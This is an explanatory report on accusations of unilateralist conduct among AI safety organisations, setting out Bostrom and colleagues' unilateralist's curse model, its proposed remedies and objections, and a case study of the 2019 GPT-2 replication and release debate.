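# Unilateralist conduct by AI safety organisations and how it is assessed

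## What it means to accuse an AI safety organisation of acting unilaterally

AI safety is a field of research, policy work and campaigning that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Its boundaries are disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest definition, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, fits poorly with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. Accusations of unilateral conduct mostly concern a narrower group, AI safety organisations, which are the research groups, companies, think tanks and campaigns whose stated main purposes include reducing severe risks from AI.

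The most severe of these is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 most commonly shared the philosopher Toby Ord's understanding of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if people survive. Many in the field expect the danger to come from superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

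To accuse an AI safety organisation of unilateralism is to say that it took a unilateralist action, meaning a step that it could take alone, that changed the situation of others with the same aim, and that those others had not agreed to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) popularised the word in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They argued that well-meaning agents who each act on their own judgment will take a harmful step too often, because the most optimistic of them decides. In everyday use, however, people also apply the word to conduct that does not fit this definition, so much of assessing an accusation is finding out which conduct the accuser means.

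### The organisations, their funders and their forums

The first AI safety organisations were research non-profits. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the field to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and it shifted its focus to AI's dangers in 2005. Safety-minded companies came later, including some frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team for a time before leaving, Amodei to start a rival company, Anthropic, and Christiano to start a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

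Campaign groups address the public more directly. One is PauseAI, whose US branch Holly Elmore founded, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Another is Stop AI, which announced a peaceful sit-in at OpenAI's gate in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). The field remains fairly small. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts about 115 organisations into seven types of actor, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 45 organisations that work outside technical research, in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy.

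Many of the people involved have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and that supplied much of the field's early money and staff. Much of the money still comes from a few donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million in grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for 2025 and a projected $1 billion for 2026. Those amounts are about 70% of the total in the bulletin's table for 2025 and a little over half of the projected total for 2026, although the table counts some money twice. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient's funds. Moskovitz also gave $29 million through the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, gave $34 million. Both men also back a newer scheme, Lightcone Commons. An organisation that embarrasses one of these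 donors may therefore cause problems for other organisations in the field as well as for itself.

Funders have mixed views about deciding alone. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers formed a panel of nine outside organisations and asked for its opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose net benefit was disputed. The opinions are not binding, and the organisers had to correct earlier messages that described the panel as having a veto. Lightcone Commons, by contrast, gives invited grantors a budget they can spend immediately at their own discretion.

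Most of the arguments about conduct take place on two websites, the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, and LessWrong, a shared blog that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists such forums, along with career advice, research and prize competitions, among the practices that hold several overlapping communities together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the result as an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, which freed researchers from academia's baggage but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. As a result, complaints about an organisation often appear as public posts, with replies from the accused underneath. The series *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, for example, covered organisations that had received more than $10 million a year, including the London start-up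 Conjecture.

### Why one group's conduct affects the rest

A badly run AI safety organisation can do more harm to others in its field than a badly run bakery does to other bakeries. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why in its discussion of "fragile fields", which lack an established reputation or an expert consensus and in which people cannot easily tell whether they are succeeding. The guide suggests that policy and strategy for advanced AI may be the riskiest area it recommends to its readers, since outsiders dispute the problem's legitimacy and a central task is to coordinate groups with conflicting interests.

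Access to officials is one resource that organisations share. The guide describes an enthusiast who pitches a half-formed project to every millionaire likely to be interested. The donors turn it down and become less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea. Similarly, ministers and legislative staff who have sat through one alarming, poorly supported briefing on AI could well have less patience for the next, whoever gives it.

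Public credibility works in a similar way, on a larger scale. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to AI safety in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. When his exchange collapsed that year, the fund dissolved, and 80,000 Hours describes the episode as a huge setback for the reputation of every cause he had claimed to support. The field has little to offset such damage. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction is by definition a unique event, so nobody can compile a record of catastrophes averted, and even a good outcome would be hard to credit to any particular project. Outsiders who cannot check the results are likely to judge the field by how its people behave.

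Some technical choices cannot be undone. When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Once others have copied the files, the developer cannot recall them. Infohazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm, raise a similar problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a newcomer who learns that some technology could serve as a weapon and publicises the fact to put pressure on policymakers, which alerts people who would use it. Bostrom and colleagues regard the problem of acting alone as worse when a step is irreversible. They add that a milder form of the problem remains when the step can be undone, because people spend resources undoing it and may waste effort working against one another.

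Companies affect one another through race dynamics, the pressure to move faster and take more risk because rivals may get ahead. When a frontier lab brings forward a release, it changes the timetable of every competitor, including those that would have preferred to wait.

### Four uses of the word

Critics use "unilateralist" for at least four kinds of conduct, and an organisation may be fairly accused of one but not the others. The examples here are invented.

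The most serious complaint is that one party, acting alone, took a step that binds everyone. Suppose six laboratories have each trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Five decide to keep theirs private. The sixth judges that defenders need the model more than attackers do, and publishes the weights. All six laboratories then have to plan for a world in which anyone can run such a model. Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, one in which each member of a group can "undertake or spoil an initiative" whatever the others do. *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, an EA Forum post with examples for people in AI safety, gives the conditions: several people could act, none needs permission, and they do not all agree that acting is good. In a spoiler case, one party binds the others by refusing to act. For example, if a minister will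 accept a joint proposal only with all six signatures, one laboratory can block it by not signing.

A milder complaint is that an organisation did not consult others before acting. For example, a think tank sends a draft bill to a senator's office without showing it to two groups that have been in talks with that office for a year. Both groups might have liked the draft, but they had no chance to say so or to mention that the senator had already rejected its main clause. Consultation would not necessarily have been enough, since the think tank could have shown the draft to everyone, heard that most of them thought it dangerous, and sent it anyway. 80,000 Hours proposes a fairly strict test, under which people with a risky project should discuss it with informed colleagues and abandon it if a significant minority still expects significant harm. Colleagues who merely think the project useless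 give little reason to stop. The guide uses "unilateralist" to mean someone who pushes ahead although many others think the project is likely to do harm.

Someone can also act unilaterally by claiming to speak for others. Suppose the director of a new campaign tells a parliamentary committee that "the AI safety community" wants a five-year ban on large models, without having consulted anyone outside her office. Other groups learn from the transcript what they are supposed to want. They can correct her and look divided, or stay silent and appear to have consented. The director has used a reputation that many organisations built, without the authority to do so. If she had given the same evidence in her own group's name, this complaint would not apply, though other groups might still wish she had spoken to them first.

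Finally, disagreeing with the majority is not in itself unilateralist action, though people sometimes call an organisation or a person unilateralist for it. For example, a researcher might publish an essay under her own name, disclosing nothing confidential, which argues that the licensing scheme most of her colleagues favour would entrench the largest companies. Her colleagues may think the essay mistaken or badly timed, but it doesn't make any decision for them, and they can still argue for the scheme. Even Bostrom and colleagues, who want agents to restrain themselves, attach the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" to one of their proposals, meaning that people should defer to the group in what they do but not in what they believe. If the essay contained an infohazard or revealed the state of a private negotiation, the verdict would be different, but the complaint would be about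 the disclosure and would apply equally to an author who agreed with the majority.

There is also a practical reason to protect dissent, which is that a group cannot weigh judgments its members keep to themselves. 80,000 Hours therefore advises readers to form their own impressions, even where they should act on a view that takes account of other people's. The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people on the site invoke the curse especially when they want to stop someone from doing something that might cause harm. A commenter on the post imagines a population in which 90 per cent take their opinion on a topic from a single guru. A naive head count would treat the guru's view as multilateral and any action against it as unilateral, even if the other 10 per cent followed many different teachers and all concluded independently that the guru was wrong. The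 example suggests that the independence of the judgments on each side matters as well as their number.

Majority views are often hard to find in AI safety. The experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* reached no consensus on the movement's mistakes. Some named its support for the leading AI companies, which they thought had contributed to race dynamics. Others named its advocacy of a pause in AI development, or a lack of independent thought in the field. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, so it probably understates the range of opinion. A critic who says an organisation defied "the community" should therefore be able to say who objected and to what.

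### Dishonesty, recklessness and competition

Critics who accuse an organisation of unilateralism often also make other charges, which need separate evidence. A charge of dishonesty, for example, depends on what the organisation said and what it believed at the time. A laboratory that announces a release weeks in advance, answers every objection in public and then goes ahead has acted unilaterally without deceiving anyone. The campaign director before the committee is a harder case. She may have lied, or she may have assumed in good faith that everyone she respected agreed with her, and the other groups suffer the same loss either way.

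Recklessness is a failure of care, and a lone decision that turned out badly is weak evidence of it. Bostrom and colleagues assume agents who want only the common good and whose errors are not biased towards or against action, yet find that these agents still carry out too many harmful initiatives. An organisation may therefore have studied a risk conscientiously for a year and still be the one that overestimated the benefit.

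Ordinary competition is the hardest thing to distinguish from unilateralism. Two think tanks that apply for the same grant, or a company that hires a rival's engineers, affect others without their agreement, so both cases fit a literal reading of the definition. But nobody expects consent in these cases, and the loss falls on a competitor. The accusation is stronger when the action damages something the whole field depends on, such as an official's trust or the time left to prepare for more capable systems. The distinction is least clear for frontier labs, because a commercial decision to release early can also intensify a race that every lab says it would like to slow.

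This report applies these distinctions to seven cases from 2019 to 2026: the release of language models against advice, plans for one group to stop all other AI projects, Conjecture's dealings with governments and funders, Anthropic's decision to build the technology it warns about, public campaigning for a halt, disruptive and violent protest, and open letters. The report uses these cases because they involve criticism among people who all fear advanced AI, and because they range from irreversible steps to signatures on a public statement.

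## The unilateralist's curse and the proposed remedies

The unilateralist's curse is a statistical effect. The most optimistic of several well-meaning agents decides for all of them, and the highest of several honest estimates is usually too high. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas first made the argument in a 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and published a journal version in 2016. They kept the mathematics but changed some of the examples and cut part of their discussion of objections.

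### The model

Suppose N agents can each carry out some initiative. Its true value is V, whoever carries it out, and all the agents want it to happen only if V is positive. None knows V, so each estimates it as V plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Each agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

Now take a harmful initiative, so that V is negative. An agent correctly holds back as long as its error is smaller than −V, the amount by which it would have to overestimate the initiative to think it good. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, one agent holds back with probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N, and the probability that at least one of them acts is

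P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so V is measured in units of a typical error. At V = −1, F(1) is about 0.84, so a lone agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four agents, the probability that at least one acts is almost exactly 50%. The other figures here come from the same formula.

| Number of agents | V = −0.5 | V = −1 | V = −2 |
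|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

Among harmful initiatives, mildly harmful ones are therefore the most likely to be carried out. The size of the agents' errors matters as much as the size of the harm. If the errors were twice as large, the chance that five agents would carry out an initiative with V = −1 would rise from 58% to 84%, the same as in the −0.5 column.

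The curse has little effect on good initiatives. When V = +1, five agents miss the initiative only if all five underestimate it enough not to act, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a related "flipside" of the curse, in which one state solves a safety problem and shares the solution, and other states are likely to adopt it.

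Bostrom and colleagues contrast the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting. Under the theorem, a group's judgment improves as the group grows, provided its members are right more often than not and err independently. The average estimate improves as more people are added, but the highest estimate gets worse. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, the most optimistic of five agents overestimates by an average of 1.16 standard deviations, and the most optimistic of ten by 1.54.

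### Auctions and vetoes

Economists had long known a version of this problem as the winner's curse. When many companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the company that most overestimates the field tends to win the auction and overpay. The same statistics apply to the unilateralist, even though the unilateralist wants to benefit everyone rather than make a profit.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) illustrates the mistake with the "wallet game", in which two people bid for the combined contents of their wallets. Each knows how much is in their own wallet, but only that the other holds between $0 and $100. A bidder with $20 might naively offer $70, their own $20 plus the $50 that the other wallet holds on average. But if the other person reasons in the same way, the bidder with $20 wins only when the other wallet holds less than $20, so the prize is worth less than $40. The naive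 bidder did not consider what winning would reveal about the other person's information.

The curse also applies in reverse in spoiler cases, where the most pessimistic agent decides. If V = +1 and any of five agents can block, the chance that somebody blocks is 58%, the same as the chance that somebody acts when V = −1. The 2016 version adds the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. It acknowledges that some vetoes reflect national interests, while others may reflect different estimates of the common good.

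### Three ways to restrain oneself

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes the principle of conformity as a solution. Under this principle, agents acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less ready to act or block alone, until neither actions nor vetoes are expected to happen too often. The paper describes three ways to comply.

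The simplest remedy is to share information and deliberate. Agents who pool what they know may come to agree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who know each other's conclusions and rationality, cannot disagree. But real people often disagree even after a thorough briefing. The agents may also be unable to identify one another, and if the dispute is about whether to disclose an infohazard, consulting widely could itself disclose it.

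Even limited consultation can reduce errors. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a difficult case correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is about 35%. If internal and outside reviewers looked for flaws in each plan and cut the error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%.

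An agent that cannot consult anyone can correct its own estimate of an initiative's value. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so it should ask what the initiative would be worth if all the others had considered it and decided against it. Sensible bidders in an auction do something similar when they bid less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent should raise its threshold for action from zero, the threshold for a lone agent, to 0.54 when there are two agents and about 1 when there are four.

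These numbers depend on several assumptions. The true values of possible initiatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so good and bad ones are equally common, and the errors have the same distribution. Every agent knows this, how many others there are, and that they all use the same threshold. An agent with only its own reading of 1 to go on would expect the initiative to be worth 0.5, but with four agents, the fact that the other three have not acted lowers the expected value to 0.

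For four agents and an initiative with V = −1, the higher threshold cuts the probability of a mistake from 50% to about 9%. But when V = +1, four agents using this threshold miss the opportunity about 6% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for naive agents. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" questions whether people can do such calculations in practice, since few real decisions come with a single number for their value or a known distribution of errors.

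Under their third remedy, agents keep their own beliefs but defer to the group in how they act. Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic person will work, even one that lets only the tallest person decide. More plausibly, agents could defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote and abide by it, or, if they cannot communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. They cite a moratorium that American microbiologists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. It held until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. National laws help less with global problems, because the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to permit it.

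A vote requires deciding who may take part. Bostrom and colleagues mostly have in mind those who are able to carry out the initiative, since they are fairly easy to identify. But they point out that this electorate could be skewed, because people who thought the initiative harmful may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. If the initiative would affect millions of others, there is also a moral case for counting them. But it seems unfair to give a vote to someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result. They leave the question open. It is awkward for AI safety because think tanks that object to a model's release have no ability to release it themselves, so a vote limited to those able to act would exclude them.

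In *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list post, Sandberg (2012) roughly compared the remedies for a group of five. By his estimate, a single agent deciding for everyone loses about half as much, relative to perfect knowledge, as five naive agents do. If all five use the corrected threshold, the loss halves again, and a majority vote halves it once more. Pooling estimates is only slightly better than voting. Working through the model shows that each halving is closer to a 40% reduction, but the ranking is the same. Sandberg therefore advised people to talk and decide jointly if they can, and otherwise to fall back on calculation, on picking one agent at random, or on deferring to a real or imagined consensus. He added that he intuitively disliked the conclusion.

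### Do people correct for the curse?

The original form of the curse assumes that agents act on their own impressions without considering what the others' inaction implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, analyses what fully rational agents would do. Suppose that several scientists each know how to write a paper that may be dangerous. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each scientist's impression of it is right with some fixed probability above one half. If everyone with a favourable impression published, a scientist's decision would matter only when all the others had unfavourable impressions, so the scientist should stay silent. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, no one could infer anything from the others' silence, and a scientist with a favourable impression would again have reason to publish.

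For rational scientists who do not communicate, the stable solution is for each one with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists whose impressions are 75% accurate, that probability is about 15%. The formulas in the post then imply that a harmful paper is published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% for naive scientists and under 2% for a majority vote. Across good and bad papers, the rational scientists are wrong about 30% of the time, while a single scientist deciding for the group would be wrong 25% of the time.

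The post adapts a jury model from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). If a conviction requires a unanimous verdict, any juror can force an acquittal alone. A vote to acquit therefore changes the outcome only when every other juror has voted to convict. Because those votes are evidence of guilt, a strategic juror may vote to convict despite private doubts. *Convicting the Innocent* shows that, when jurors vote this way, a unanimity rule can produce a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that larger juries may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

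Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this on groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many participants voted to convict when their own information pointed to innocence, so at least some people make the correction the theory calls for. But juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) argues that if jurors can communicate, or if a mistrial is possible, there are general conditions under which they vote sincerely and unanimity outperforms every other rule. This supports deliberation and is a reason not to treat every consensus requirement as a defect.

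*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test. It reports eight experiments, some with elected policymakers and doctors, on cases where everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information. In one experiment, only one of two boxes held a prize, and the group would open box A unless at least one member insisted on box B. Each member privately received a hint of known reliability. Baldava (2025), in *Unilateralist*, built a simulation of this game from the published data. In Baldava's fitted curves, people in a group of three impose box B once they are about 76% confident in it, close to the optimum of 75%. In a group of 50, they do so at about 77%, although the optimum is about 97%.

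These figures are approximate and second-hand, but if they are right, people are suitably cautious in very small groups and fail to become more cautious as the group grows. The evidence from auctions is mixed. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* lists mineral rights, book rights and baseball contracts among the markets where researchers have repeatedly observed the winner's curse, but *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions in which firms bid impressively rationally. Professional bidders get prompt feedback on what they bought. A group deciding whether to publish a dangerous idea may never learn whether it was right, so it has less chance to improve with practice.

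### Where the assumptions hold

The model applies to people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. Several of the paper's historical examples fit this poorly. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, where their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. This is the paper's clearest case of harm, but Austin reportedly wanted a touch of home and some hunting. He exposed others to harm for his own enjoyment, which was reckless or selfish whether or not anyone else could have imported rabbits.

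In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the result. They thought that undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and all had kept it secret. Each had military reasons for secrecy, so their silence is weak evidence that they had independently judged publication to be against the common good. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

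The physicist Joseph Rotblat, an example added to the paper in 2016, is a better fit. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission could set off an enormous explosion, assumed correctly that others were doing similar experiments, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. AI safety organisations probably have more of a common aim with each other than the magazine had with the nuclear powers, but they also compete for money, staff and credit, and people tend to overrate plans they came up with themselves.

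If everyone has read the same few essays, their errors will be similar. This weakens the curse, because five people who think alike are less likely to include one who makes a freak misjudgment. With V = −1 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two agents' errors, the probability that at least one of five agents acts is about 41%, compared with 58% if their errors are independent. If the errors were identical, it would be 16%, the same as for one person.

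Correlated errors also make the majority's opinion less informative. Nine people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent people, and adding more people with the same correlation would never bring the total above two. A note in the 2013 paper cites work showing that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but a lone dissenter who has reached a conclusion by a different route may still deserve more weight than a head count would give. The commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* who imagined a population led by a single guru supports this with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that when forecasters who usually disagree come to agree, one should be more confident than any of them. Pressure to conform destroys that kind of evidence, and the commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

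A bias shared by the whole group is a different problem. If everyone is too optimistic, even a lone agent may do harm, and a vote will not help much. If everyone is too pessimistic, the curse might usefully offset the bias, although the authors think this may be rare.

In the model, every agent's estimate is equally reliable, so an outlier's estimate is probably wrong by chance. In practice, the outlier may know something the others don't. An engineer who has tested a system, for example, has good reason to discount the opinions of nine people who have only read about it. The paper recognises this difficulty when it discusses voting, since outsiders may lack a crucial fact that nobody can safely tell them. It suggests that insiders could imagine how the others would vote if they knew that fact.

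Unequal ability can also make the curse worse. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* observes that organisations with poor judgment will more often mistake a bad idea for a good one and then carry it out badly. People who are more willing to take risks will also act more often. Both points conflict with the assumption that V is the same whoever acts, and they suggest that real unilateral action could do more damage than the formula implies.

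The agents in the model face one decision and can only act or refrain. Real initiatives usually come in several versions. A group can publish part of a result, delay for six months, or run a small, reversible trial, and people who object to the full version may accept one of these. The model also leaves out bargaining. Two advocacy groups with incompatible plans, for example, might agree on a third plan that both consider second best.

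Few campaigns succeed through one organisation's efforts alone, but needing an ally offers less protection than one might expect. If an initiative with V = −1 requires two willing agents out of ten, it still has about a 49% chance of going ahead.

### Objections to the principle of conformity

The most obvious objection to the principle is historical. "The Unilateralist's Curse" concedes that it is not clear that following the principle in the past would have made things better, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who had access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. The 2013 version of the paper also called it embarrassing that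 the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, but the published version left him out.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who failed. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have counted the American public as voters, although this reply gives anyone who wants to act some freedom to choose a favourable electorate. Their main answer is that past societies were perhaps so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If so, curing the curse without also reducing deference could have done harm. They think that scientists now win honours for originality, and that the old deference may have largely gone.

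Another explanation in the 2013 paper is luck. Gambling on new ideas might have been unwise on the evidence available at the time but paid off anyway. If the past was lucky, people today should simply adopt the principle, but if the curse was offsetting excessive deference, they first need to know how much of that deference remains.

David Hornbein argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that group loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already slow progress, and that a general principle of conformity would slow it further. His heroes include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Tubman and Schindler defied people whose aims they rejected, so the model of the curse, which assumes shared aims, does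 not apply to them. Semmelweis is a stronger example, since the doctors who dismissed him also wanted their patients to live.

Hornbein allows for caution over matters such as weapons technology, but says that the dangers there are already widely understood and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Some of his readers replied that unilateral action may be good until a technology arrives that makes a single irreversible mistake possible. Another reader answered that people in any era could have said this about their own time. Hornbein's practical advice applies whichever side is right. He says that someone who wants to stop an initiative should identify the specific harm, because the curse alone cannot show that the initiative is harmful.

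The unilateralist's curse cannot justify giving individuals a veto. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, considers a forum where any member of a panel can block a post as an infohazard. A panel member who blocks a post that all the others consider harmless is acting unilaterally, just like an author who publishes against everyone's advice. Davis suspects that people sometimes cite the curse to protect an interest group's power. One commenter replied that panel members could vote instead, which is what the theory recommends. Another noted that a veto does not always prevent the action, since those blocked by the UN Security Council can often go ahead without its approval.

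The 2013 paper included a related worry, which its authors later cut, that the principle helps already powerful groups hold together. If each boss in a criminal cartel can break it up by leaving, the rest of society is better off when the bosses act on their own judgment. An appeal for unity within a field may likewise serve the field's leading organisations more than it serves the public.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Many institutions already cope with individual error. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. Most entrepreneurs are probably too optimistic about their own companies, yet society benefits because they try. In such cases, one person's decision to go ahead does not settle the outcome,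 so a mistaken decision is tolerable.

Armstrong names three areas where this protection is weak: small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Catastrophes are too rare for institutions to learn from, and because there is little data, experts rely on models that give widely different answers. In the formula, this means larger errors, which make the curse worse. He says future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, combines all three. He also argues that a large company should distrust its first estimate of a product's benefits, because it can reach so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw the product. He thinks a small company has less need to worry.

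## Releasing language models against advice: the GPT-2 copy and EleutherAI

Publishing a model's weights fits the theory of the unilateralist's curse better than most real decisions do, because it is irreversible and needs nobody's permission. In June 2019 a student announced that he would publish a copy of the GPT-2 model that OpenAI had decided to keep private, but then changed his mind. Less than three years later, EleutherAI, a group he had co-founded, published a much larger model, reportedly after private warnings about the project.

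### OpenAI's decision

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could continue a prompt for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the possible misuses. OpenAI therefore released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the others and the training code and data. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to limit how many would do so at first while the field discussed the implications.

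Much of the reaction in the news and on Twitter dismissed this as a publicity stunt, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post that collects documents from the debate. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release, although its author was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released the model. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, questioned the almost universal assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

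### Leahy's copy

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who later founded Conjecture, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it. Google lent him most of the computing power free through a programme for researchers. He published his code and two smaller models straight away. One was slightly larger than the 355-million-parameter version that OpenAI had released in May, which made it the largest GPT-2 model then open to the public. He said he would release the full-sized copy on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

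Leahy explained his reasons in an essay of about 11,000 words, which argued that the technology might push society to deal with online misinformation properly. He asked readers to prove him wrong, and several people tried. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked to him for about an hour. They told him that OpenAI had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested. Clark also described possible dangers of the model, but Leahy still wasn't convinced.

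Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then changed Leahy's mind by arguing that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers will need an established habit of respecting one another's safety concerns, even mistaken ones. On 13 June, a week after his announcement, Leahy said he would not release the largest model. He stood by most of his first essay and reported that many of the people who had contacted him, perhaps a majority, fully supported him. A vote among them might therefore have favoured release, although people who write to someone about a bold plan are hardly a representative group.

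By then Leahy also knew that his copy was much weaker than he had claimed. *Addendum*, a short post he published the same day, compares its scores with those of OpenAI's model on three standard tests. The scores are perplexities, which measure a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. OpenAI's announcement also listed the best results from earlier models, and Leahy's copy did worse than all of them.

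| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Best result before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

Leahy blamed the weak performance on differences in his training setup. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had guessed some settings. He had also collected his own data and used a different optimisation method that needed less memory. He overlooked the problem because he had barely tested the model. He had let training and test data mix, used measures without understanding their mathematics, and produced his sample texts with a half-trained version. He had assumed that similar code on similar hardware would give a similar model, and he admitted he had "acted rashly". He now thought the copy less dangerous than OpenAI's smallest model, though somebody might save computing power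 by using it as a starting point.

The LessWrong post praised Leahy for avoiding the unilateralist's curse. One commenter answered that withholding such a weak model was purely symbolic, and Leahy agreed that it was largely a gesture. Another commenter thought Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum. The post's author replied that Shlegeris, whose argument had changed Leahy's mind, had confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement.

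Unlike the naive agents in the theory, Leahy consulted widely before deciding whether to release the model, which would have been irreversible. But he planned to release it unless somebody persuaded him not to, whereas the principle of conformity would have made him more reluctant to act while others with the same aim disagreed. He had also published training code, which OpenAI was deliberately withholding, before anyone could object. Critics later called this hasty because the code could have helped people with computing power but little engineering skill to train better models. The harm was probably small, since the code had produced a poor model.

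### Others publish, and OpenAI follows

In August, OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". The company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-sized model. Teams at the software company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted similar staged releases.

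Before the end of the month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-sized copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported results similar to OpenAI's on most tests. Google again supplied the computing power, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The researchers argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could build the model, many other people could too, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. They had tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success.

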